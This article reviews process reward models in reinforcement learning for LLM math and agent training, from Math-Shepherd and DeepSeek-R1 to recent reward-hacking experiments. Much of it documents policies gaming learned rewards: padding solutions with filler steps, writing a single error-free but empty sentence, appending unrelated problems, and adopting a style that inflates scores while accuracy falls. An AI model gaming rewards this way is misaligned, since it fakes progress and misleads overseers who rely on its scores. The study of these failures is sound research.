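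There was an early sign of trouble, too. The researchers took Mistral-7B before and after PPO training with the PRM, drew 256 solutions per problem from each version, and selected among them with reward models built on Mistral-7B:

| Selection method | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.9% | 87.4% | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| ORM | 86.2% | 87.6% | 36.4% | 41.3% |
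| PRM | 87.1% | 88.4% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Vote weighted by PRM | 86.3% | 89.1% | 38.3% | 43.5% |

On MATH-500, the PRM beat the vote by 2.2 points before training and lost to it by 1.2 points afterwards. The researchers think their original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. The ORM fell behind the vote as well, although this policy had never trained on the ORM's scores. That suggests the policy had outgrown both scorers, and not just that it had learned to fool the PRM. (The deficits are only about half a dozen problems out of 500, and the weighted vote still did best.)

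The second early report, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), introduced GRPO and used it to compare process with outcome supervision on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Process supervision did better on two benchmarks, but the researchers published only curves and didn't state the margin. The paper's better-known results, 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, come from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and aren't part of this comparison.

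The outcome side of this comparison also used a learned reward model, trained on whether answers were right. So both early papers show that a learned model scoring steps can beat a learned model scoring whole solutions, but neither shows that it beats GRPO or PPO with rewards taken directly from the answer key.

*DeepSeekMath* also reports that after reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model did better under majority voting, but the share of problems with at least one right answer among its samples did not rise. Training had made right answers more common on problems the model could already sometimes solve. A reranker has much the same effect but requires extra computation for every question.

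The researchers foresaw some of the later difficulties. They expected an old reward model to become inadequate as the policy changed, so they tried retraining it on the policy's new solutions mixed with 10% of the old data. Two rounds of retraining improved accuracy, with most of the gain in the first. They also criticized existing algorithms for treating the reward signal as fully reliable, even though about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, a figure they took from a discussion on the dataset's GitHub page.

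### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

Zhihong Shao and Peiyi Wang worked on both of these papers and were core contributors to DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The DeepSeek-R1 paper is the best-known report against using process rewards in training, and some of its contributors had already used them successfully.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with GRPO. It received a verifiable reward for a correct answer and a second reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised it further to 86.7%.

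DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, neither a PRM nor an ORM. The researchers had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. This objection applies to learned rewards in general. A comparison with the earlier training runs shows how much the setting had changed:

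| | *Math-Shepherd* | *DeepSeekMath* | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active per token |
| Maximum length | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Reward | Learned model | Learned model | Rules |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The KL coefficient (the $\beta$ of the training objective) was forty times smaller for R1-Zero, though the coefficients are only roughly comparable because the algorithms and reward scales differ. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point. Letting the policy move that far is riskier with a learned scorer, which is accurate mainly on text like its training data, than with an answer key, which works the same way however strange the reasoning becomes.

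The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, discusses PRMs in a section on unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek tried a PRM, and the researchers give three reasons why the approach may not succeed.

The first difficulty is defining a step in general reasoning. A short solution to a school problem divides naturally into lines, but in 30,000 tokens of reasoning with false starts and repeated checks, one line might contain a whole argument and the next only the word "wait".

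The second is that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct. DeepSeek's researchers doubt that automatic labels are good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. *Math-Shepherd* found errors in automatic labels even on grade-school problems. Its researchers checked their hard rollout labels against 160 steps that they had labelled by hand. With four rollouts per step, 86% of the automatic labels were right. More rollouts made the labels less accurate, because extra attempts gave a wrong step more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

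The third objection, which applies to learned rewards in general, is that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it takes substantial resources. In *Math-Shepherd*'s reranking tests, a small reward model scoring a larger policy's solutions did worse than a majority vote. If the same is true in training, a policy of R1's size would need a very large PRM, and DeepSeek would have had to run it on every solution the policy generated. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million solutions, at 512 per step.

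DeepSeek's researchers consider PRMs good at reranking a model's top answers and at guiding a search, and they cite Snell and colleagues for the latter. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, they found a PRM's advantages limited compared with the computation it added, so the PRM may still have helped somewhat.

### How strong is DeepSeek's evidence?

DeepSeek published much less about the PRM experiment than about the model that replaced it. The section on unsuccessful attempts gives no training curve for the PRM and no figures for how much it helped or how much compute it used. Readers can't tell whether accuracy rose and then collapsed, rose a little and levelled off, or never rose. The researchers support their claim that reward hacking is inevitable by citing a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on the overoptimization of reward models, but show no results from a PRM.

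DeepSeek does document one case of reward hacking, but it involved a helpfulness model rather than a process reward model. DeepSeek trained this model for everyday requests, which have no answer key, on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another language model judging which response in each pair was better. During reinforcement learning with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the policy's success rate on Codeforces programming problems fell.

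The helpfulness model's training data contained no reasoning questions, and the model scored only the final summary that the user sees, so it isn't surprising that its scores stopped tracking programming skill. The example shows that a policy of this size can raise a learned reward while its reasoning gets worse, but not how quickly a PRM trained to find mathematical errors would fail.

DeepSeek kept the helpfulness model but used it only briefly. In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, the researchers added preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. They also let a language model judge reasoning answers, provided it could compare them with a known correct answer. They reported that this worked well for short answers and resisted hacking about as well as rules did. They seem to have wanted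 a fixed reference for the reward, whether a program or a language model did the checking.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper states that its failures don't mean these approaches can't produce effective reasoning models. But R1-Zero does show that a strong base model can learn to reason at length without step scores.

The base model's strength is important because GRPO learns nothing about correctness from a group in which every answer is wrong. R1-Zero drew 16 solutions per question. If each solution is right with probability 0.156, its starting accuracy on AIME, the chance that the group contains at least one right answer is

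$$1 - (1-0.156)^{16} \approx 0.93.$$

With a success probability of 0.01, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is only 0.15, so the policy learns nothing from most groups. These figures assume that every problem is equally hard. In practice, some groups contain only right answers and others only wrong ones. In principle, step scores therefore help most when the policy is weak or the problems are very hard.

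DeepSeek's results with smaller models partly fit this. In early tests, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one made no meaningful progress on AIME with reinforcement learning alone, and their answers became longer and repetitive. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' limited capacity and recommends larger base models. But it also reports that Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-trained version. So a small model can learn this way if it starts with enough mathematical skill.

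### Tree search and the value of unfinished reasoning

DeepSeek's second unsuccessful attempt also scored partial solutions, this time to guide Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers followed AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that mastered board games through search and self-play, to try to produce better training data. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and searched for answers with the help of a value model, which predicts how well a partial solution will turn out. They then trained both the policy and the value model on the solutions they found and repeated the process. Each round was meant to improve both models for the next search.

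The researchers blame the failure on the size of the search space and the difficulty of training the value model. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around a hundred thousand. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but then the model could get stuck on solutions that were better only than their close neighbours. The value model guided every step of the search, so its quality limited the quality of the solutions, and it was hard to train well enough for the next round to improve on the last.

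DeepSeek's researchers still think tree search, like PRMs, can help at inference, provided it has a pretrained value model. But they couldn't get repeated self-improvement to work.

In the same supplement, the researchers explain why long reasoning makes prediction harder for PPO's value model. The longer a response gets, the more likely the model writing it is to reflect on and revise earlier work, so an early passage may be a poor guide to the final answer. They don't apply this argument to PRMs. A step-correctness PRM doesn't have to predict whether the final answer will be right, but a success-probability PRM does, so it should face the same problem.

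One of DeepSeek's experiments bears on this, though the researchers present it as a point about tuning. PPO's usual formula for advantages has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much it relies on the value model's later predictions. Suppose that only the final answer earns a reward, $R$, that later rewards count in full, and that $V_t$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the advantage of a token with $L$ more tokens to follow is

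$$A_t = \lambda^L R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda^{l-1}V_{t+l} - V_t.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the sum disappears and the advantage is $R - V_t$, the actual result minus the baseline. When $\lambda$ is 0.95 and 100 tokens follow, the actual result has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Nearly all the rest of the weight is on predictions about unfinished text.

DeepSeek compared PPO at two values of its λ parameter with GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. At 0.95, the default in most open-source code, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, it nearly matched GRPO. Training went better when PPO used predictions about partial solutions only as a baseline. These predictions came from PPO's own value model, not a separately trained PRM, so the result is suggestive at best.

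R1-Zero's writing also changed during training. DeepSeek counted words that signal reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and their frequency rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. A PRM trained on the early solutions would have had few examples of this style in its training data, so DeepSeek would probably have had to retrain it during the run.

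### Kimi k1.5 and the case for wrong turns

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 at about the same time as R1 and also reported state-of-the-art results from reinforcement learning without PRMs, value functions or Monte Carlo tree search. It emphasised long contexts and better policy optimization, and presented the absence of the more complex techniques as a virtue. Moonshot reported only that its method didn't need a PRM, which is a weaker claim than DeepSeek's report that it tried one and dropped it.

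Moonshot did, however, give a reason to be wary of scoring unfinished reasoning. Suppose a partial solution has two possible next steps: one that leads straight to the answer, and one that contains an error the model may later correct. A value function will prefer the first step and penalize the second. Moonshot's developers argue that the second can be extremely useful for training, because recovering from a mistake gives the model practice at trial and error. A reward based only on the final answer gives the whole attempt full credit if the model recovers and gets the answer right.

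As a made-up example, suppose a policy chooses equally often between a right step, which leaves a 0.9 chance of success, and a wrong step, which leaves a 0.6 chance. Its chance of success before choosing is 0.75, so an accurate value function gives the wrong step an advantage of 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. If the next step catches the error and brings the chance back up to 0.9, that step gets an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. Accurate scores would therefore discourage the mistake and still encourage the recovery.

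The argument is therefore stronger against a scorer that marks everything after the first error as wrong, because such a scorer gives no credit for the recovery. It also has some force if exploring helps later learning more than it helps solve the current problem, since ordinary success probabilities don't measure the benefit to later learning.

Giving full credit to the whole episode rewards pointless detours along with useful ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, DeepLearning.AI reports that Kimi k1.5's long responses were more accurate but took a lot of computation to generate, so Moonshot added a second round of reinforcement learning to shorten them. Average length fell by about 20% on the 2024 AIME and 10% on MATH-500. Rewarding brevity let Moonshot reduce the waste without judging which steps were useful.

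According to the same article, OpenAI, which created PRM800K, has disclosed little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, beyond team members' remarks that reinforcement learning improved the model's chain of thought. Those remarks are consistent with training with or without process rewards, so o1's success is not evidence for or against them.

### Process rewards in agent training

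Rules worked for R1 and Kimi k1.5 because the training problems had checkable answers. DeepSeek later used a learned verifier for mathematical proofs, in DeepSeekMath-V2, because a proof has no final answer to check. Agents carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. A program can often check the final result, but the agent may take dozens of actions to get there. If a coding agent fixes a bug in 50 steps and all the tests pass, GRPO with only a verifiable reward gives the step that found the bug the same advantage as a step that opened an irrelevant file.

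To deal with this, the Chinese company MiniMax reported adding process rewards when it trained its M2.5 model, released in February 2026. These rewards were based on the quality of the agent's output throughout a task. MiniMax also rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, using an estimate of how long the task would take in real time. It trained the model in more than a hundred thousand agent setups and environments, with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, about six times R1-Zero's initial limit.

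DeepSeek's first two objections are less serious for agents. An agent's work divides into steps because each action gets a response from the environment. Some steps are also easy to judge, since a program can tell whether a command ran or a tool call had the right format. But these checks don't need a PRM. The term "process reward" is broader in agent training than in mathematics, and can mean either a fixed penalty for a malformed tool call or a learned estimate of how useful an action was. A fixed penalty is harder to hack than a learned score, but it gives much less information about whether the agent is making progress.

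MiniMax's account therefore shows that a developer of large models found process rewards worth including, but not how much they contributed. In *Forge*, a post about its training system, MiniMax credits M2.5's gains to its training algorithm together with a "composite reward design". It doesn't separate the effects of the process rewards, the reward for speed and the algorithm.

Rewards for results are still central to MiniMax's training. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, a technical report from May 2026, describes training tasks set in workspaces where the agent's code can run, with rewards based on the artifacts the agent produces.

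## What do models learn when trained on process scores?

DeepSeek gave reward hacking as a reason for dropping its PRM but published no example of it. Experiments with much smaller models provide examples, along with reward curves and the text the policies ended up writing. Some policies learned to pad their solutions with steps that score well but achieve nothing. Others wrote text that is correct but empty, or solutions in a style that the PRM overrates. The type of failure depended largely on what the PRM's scores measured and how training combined them into a reward.

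### Padding

In October 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the clearest comparison. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, with PPO for five epochs (passes through the training problems) and tested it on MATH. One run used only a verifiable reward, while others added either an ORM's score or the sum of a PRM's step scores. The PRM started from the same Qwen model and learned from hard rollout labels, based on eight attempts per step by a 7-billion-parameter model.

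The researchers measured accuracy both with greedy decoding, where the policy always picks its most probable next token, and with random sampling:

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Verifiable reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Verifiable reward + ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Verifiable reward + PRM, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Verifiable reward + normalised PRM, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
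| Verifiable reward + normalised PRM, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |

With the raw PRM scores, greedy accuracy fell to less than half its level before training. That figure is from the first epoch because performance got much worse later. Normalising the step scores, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath*, only delayed the collapse. After two epochs, the normalised run was within a point of the run without a PRM, so the problem would have been easy to miss in a shorter experiment.

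The ORM made practically no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because an ORM only estimates whether the answer is right, which training already determines from the answer key.

One sample shows what the policy had learned from the raw step scores. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve" as its first five steps, without giving a formula or doing any calculation. The PRM scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were single words or emojis and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return for the whole solution was 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, the policy must have written more than 140 steps.

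The weights in the reward make this unsurprising. A right answer added 5 to the reward, and each step added its score. A correct five-step solution with scores of 0.95 would earn 9.75, but eleven filler steps with the same scores would earn more without any answer. Even a step that scores 0.13, like the one that read "nothing", would earn as much as a right answer if repeated 39 times.

The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.1, so a step that scores 0.9 offsets the penalty for 9 nats of drift. Since $e^9$ is about 8,100, a policy that writes such a step with near certainty still gains as long as the reference model would have written it more than about once in 8,000 attempts. Repetition probably incurs an even smaller penalty, because a language model that has just read the same line ten times usually assigns a high probability to repeating it.

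Gao and colleagues confirmed the incentive without further training by editing finished solutions. They added lines such as "Step done." to the end or repeated a step from the middle. The PRM's summed scores were far higher for the padded versions than for the reference solution. Penalizing length did not remove the incentive.

The labels help explain why filler scored so well. "Understand pattern" leaves the problem solvable, so it gets a positive hard rollout label. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues more generally that success probabilities estimated with a strong model can give trivial steps undeserved credit. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the model that completed the solutions was more than four times the size of the policy.

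*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes PRM reward hacking mainly to summing step rewards. But one of its runs without summing also collapsed, within five gradient steps, after long and repetitive solutions passed the answer check.

A PRM can create an incentive to pad solutions even if it isn't faulty. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) showed this without training a policy in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*. They used VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Each step is labeled 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. The researchers added up each solution's labels, added 1 for a right answer, and found the solution to each question with the highest total.

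With these rewards, a right solution with four good steps gets 5. A wrong solution with nine good steps and one bad one gets 8. The results for the whole dataset were:

| | Top-ranked | Not top-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 7.4% | 44.8% |
| Wrong answer | 3.2% | 44.6% |

So about 30% of the top-ranked solutions were wrong. The 44.8% figure overstates the problem because it includes right solutions that ranked below a longer right solution. Training on that preference would make a policy wordier but not necessarily less accurate. Forbes and colleagues also gave a right answer no more weight than one good step, so a wrong solution could easily outrank a right one. But a larger weight is not always enough, since Gao and colleagues gave a right answer at least the weight of five steps and the policy still learned to pad.

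Averaging the step scores limits the reward, but padding can still raise it. Suppose a PRM marks two of a solution's ten steps as wrong, for an average of 0.8. If the policy splits the easy steps until the solution has 40 steps, with the same two errors, the average rises to 0.95. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *EST-PRM* that extra steps raise an average exactly when they score above it. When the researchers inserted redundant steps into existing solutions, the scores from one popular PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases.

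*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports the same thing during training. The PRM was a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote out a judgment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO. When the verdict counted for 60% of the reward and the share of steps judged correct for 40%, the policy's solutions got steadily longer. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, because it spread simple operations over several lines. Both solutions were correct, but this version of the reward gave the worst accuracy of the four tested.

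Another version of the reward had the opposite effect. Each step in a solution with $K$ steps earned $+1/K$ if the PRM judged it correct and $-1/K$ if not. A correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution, and the policy learned to put its whole solution in one step. A small detail of the formula can determine whether a policy learns to write more steps or fewer.

Padding also occurs outside problem solving. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques and receives a process reward when they resemble human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

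### Correct but empty text

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a PRM's scores as the reward. They tried two PRMs that measure different things. The first, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores the correctness of each step and is meant to locate the first error in a solution, so they used the lowest step score as the reward.

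Within the first 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no error, so a step-correctness score of 1 is accurate, but the reward measured only the absence of errors. Under the minimum rule, further steps can't raise a perfect score and might lower it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solves hardly any AIME problems, so a real attempt would almost certainly contain a mistake.

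*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) briefly reports a similar result with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When it was trained on process scores alone, its responses became shorter and eventually turned into meaningless strings. The method compares the score of each part of a solution with an average. Ding and colleagues think that training made low-scoring early parts less probable, and also the better steps after them, because the policy can only reach those steps by writing the early parts first.

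These policies wrote progressively shorter responses, while Gao and colleagues' policy wrote progressively longer ones. This difference is consistent with their rewards. Every additional step increases a sum of positive scores, but additional text can lower a reward based on the minimum score or on scores relative to an average.

Correct text can also be useless because it answers a different question. Rahman and colleagues saw this before they added format checks to their reward. After attempting the given problem, the policy would append an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, the problem was to find how many minutes a morning walk takes, and the right answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward of 1.0. With the two reward models that judged individual steps, the reward reached its maximum within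 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME dropped to near zero. Rahman and colleagues fixed this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

How much do PRMs depend on the question at all? Tiwari and colleagues tested this by editing existing solutions and measuring how the scores changed. The solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human experts have marked where the errors are. Four kinds of edit changed only the wording or the order of a solution, and a good PRM should ignore them. The others broke the reasoning or the connection between the solution and the question. These are the average changes in score for the Qwen PRM and for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which gives success-probability scores:

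| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder statements within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen PRM gave much lower scores to solutions whose numbers contradicted the question, but deleting the question hardly changed its scores. This is understandable for a step-correctness score, since a calculation can be right whatever it is for. It also means that the score contains little information about whether a step makes progress, which the empty sentence did not.

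The averages hide some large misses. The Qwen PRM barely lowered the scores of many solutions with an unfounded assumption, while it gave many others zero. Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but those results are inconsistent. The averages show a larger drop for the Qwen PRM, while the histograms show that the Skywork PRM penalised most mismatches and the Qwen PRM missed them.

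### Persuasive style

In Tiwari and colleagues' second training run, the reward came from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Skywork PRM. Its scores are success probabilities, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. The policy and the problems were the same as before. This time the policy kept writing solutions, but they were elaborate and their reasoning was flawed. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of its 30 problems.

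To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers had the trained policy attempt the 2025 AIME, which it had not seen in training. They then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again:

| Solutions to the 2025 AIME | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| From the trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

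Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02. A PRM's scores can therefore depend little on style in ordinary solutions and still rise when training leads a model to adopt a particular style.

The remaining 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems hardly moved. At least some of it probably came from content that looks like progress, such as extra derivations and more complicated methods. The split between style and content comes from one training run with one PRM, so I don't expect the 43% to carry over to other models.

 

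Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning, but their results are more mixed. A pure fluency detector wouldn't lower its score by 0.85 when only the numbers in the question change, and the Qwen PRM correctly scored its policy's one sentence as error-free. The conclusion fits the Skywork run better. The researchers also searched for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked very well against the small Skywork PRM but much less well or not at all against the two larger PRMs.

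Success-probability scores are probably prone to this failure because the scorer has to predict whether a solution will turn out right, usually without working out the answer itself. In its training data, solutions that looked thorough and confident were presumably right more often, so appearance helped predict correctness. Training the policy on the scores then makes that appearance common in wrong solutions too. Using only the last score makes the problem worse, because an early mistake doesn't lower the reward if the ending is convincing enough.

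### Small policies, hard problems and missing answer checks

All of these policies were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A larger policy might find subtler ways to raise its reward, or it might solve enough problems to gain more from correct solutions. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

The difficulty of the problems matters at least as much. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems, almost all of which were too hard for it. The policy wrote almost no correct solutions for training to reinforce, so nearly the only way to raise the reward was to reinforce incorrect solutions that scored well. Neither PRM prevented this in the two runs, but the runs are weak evidence of how the same PRMs would work on problems that the policy solves a third of the time.

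Neither run included a verifiable reward, and neither did Ding and colleagues' run on process scores alone. Adding one would probably have made little difference on the AIME problems, because nearly every solution would have received zero for its answer. It should help more on easier problems, if the step scores can't outweigh it. Gao and colleagues included a verifiable reward, but their policy still collapsed because the sum of the step scores had no limit.

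Rahman and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a PRM can work without an answer key. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate 113,000 worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems. The PRM generated a reasoned assessment of each step, followed by a verdict of 0 or 1 on the whole solution. That verdict was the reward, with the format checks in place. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a verifiable reward and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Random rewards produced no improvement, so the gain depended on the PRM's judgments.

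The model had fewer ways to exploit this reward than the ones that failed. Adding steps did not increase it, and an empty solution would presumably not get a favourable verdict. But it also lost much of the intended benefit of step scores, because every token in a solution received the same advantage.

Short training runs can miss failures that appear later. Gao and colleagues' normalised scores looked harmless for two epochs, and in an experiment with an agent, the decline began only after 400 steps. But the policy with the Qwen PRM collapsed within 100 training steps, and a run by Gadetsky and colleagues with a supervised PRM and a verifiable reward failed before its first checkpoint.

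That experiment comes from *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the policy, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game, with commands such as "go to shelf 1". The PRM estimated the chance of success after each action, based on 10,000 of the agent's earlier attempts. Online DPO, the training method, compares pairs of responses and makes the higher-scoring one more probable, so the policy couldn't benefit from accumulating step rewards. The agent's success rate still fell from 82% to 70% while its process reward kept rising.

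Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success directly, by training several reward models on different parts of the data. Disagreement among the models might have served as a warning, but all of their scores kept rising.

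## Why can the same scores work for selection and fail in training?

The Qwen PRM that gave full marks to one empty sentence is a fairly good scorer of ordinary solutions. Its scores dropped sharply, for instance, when the numbers in a question no longer matched the work. An invented example shows how a PRM can be useful for choosing among solutions and still ruin a training run. Suppose it gives these step-correctness scores to three solutions to the same problem:

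| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reaches the right answer | 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.90 | 2.77 |
| B: reaches a wrong answer | 0.95, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.85 |
| C: restates the problem in ten steps and never answers | 0.97 each | 0.97 | 9.70 |

These are good scores. A beats B under both rules, B's lowest score falls on the step where it goes wrong, and C's steps really do contain no errors. But C comes out on top under both rules. (The product puts A ahead of C by 0.79 to 0.74, though a seven-step version of C would win there too.)

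Now suppose that before reinforcement learning, the policy writes solutions like A in 30% of its attempts and solutions like C once in 100,000, and that the rest look like B. A sample of eight contains an A 94% of the time and a C less than 0.01% of the time, so best-of-8 is right about 94% of the time. The PRM scores C above A, but this rarely affects which solution is selected because C is almost never in the sample. Reinforcement learning on the same scores makes high-scoring solutions more common, and the policy with the highest possible reward writes only C.

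Training can also reach C gradually, because each restating step added to A raises its sum, from 2.77 to 3.74 with the first and to 4.71 with the second. A large run could also sample C in full. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million solutions, which would include about 50 complete copies of C at its original sampling rate.

Several differences between selection and training help explain why a flaw that hardly matters in one can be so damaging in the other.

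### How far the outputs move

Best-of-N can only return something the policy has written. N attempts give C at most N times the chance of turning up that a single attempt does, so best-of-N can make any solution at most N times as likely. *BOND* (2024), which trains a policy to match the best-of-N distribution, derives that distribution exactly and arrives at the same limit. Measured by KL divergence, the shift away from the original policy is at most

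$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

That comes to 1.20 nats at N = 8, 3.17 at N = 64 and 5.93 at N = 1,024. Even the 1,860 solutions per problem in Lightman and colleagues' main test allow only 6.53 nats.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. If a policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N gets. For long solutions, the formula should be close to exact at ordinary values of N, because the policy hardly ever writes the same text twice.

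Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update changes the policy that produces the next batch. To produce C almost every time, the policy has to move about 11.5 nats, which is the logarithm of 100,000. According to the formula, best-of-N would need an N of about 270,000 to move that far.

The best-known measurements of what happens as the distance grows come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment and label pairs of responses. Then they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against the small models, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the score from the large model, which served as the true score. It rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is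 the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the true score improves and $b$ how soon the improvement turns into a loss. With made-up values of 1 and 0.2, best-of-N would peak at $d$ = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes an N of about 1,400. At 25 nats, the whole gain would be gone. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

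Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to raise the true score, and also to lower it. A KL of 10 nats therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. A policy can change in many ways that are unrelated to the reward but still add to the divergence. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the two looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true score. In their setting, training was no worse than selection as long as it stopped in time.

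Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. With or without the penalty, the true score depended on how far the policy had moved. The true score also peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

These curves come from preference models, which learn which of two responses people would like better. The prompts were general instructions, and the experiments didn't sum step scores or check answers. The curves are evidence that a learned reward can rise while quality falls, but the distances don't apply to PRMs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the pattern isn't specific to PPO.

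### Text unlike the scorer's training data

A PRM learns from labelled solutions, nearly all of which are real attempts at a problem. Solutions A and B resemble those attempts, so there is some reason to trust their scores. Solution C does not, so the PRM could have given it any score. But 0.97 is accurate for C's steps, so unfamiliar text doesn't cause the problem there.

The problem is clearer if the policy starts to introduce its faulty steps with "by a standard identity", a phrase that appeared almost only in correct solutions in the PRM's training data. B's scores might then rise from 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.95, 0.91 and 0.93. B would now beat A under both the minimum and the sum, with the same wrong answer as before.

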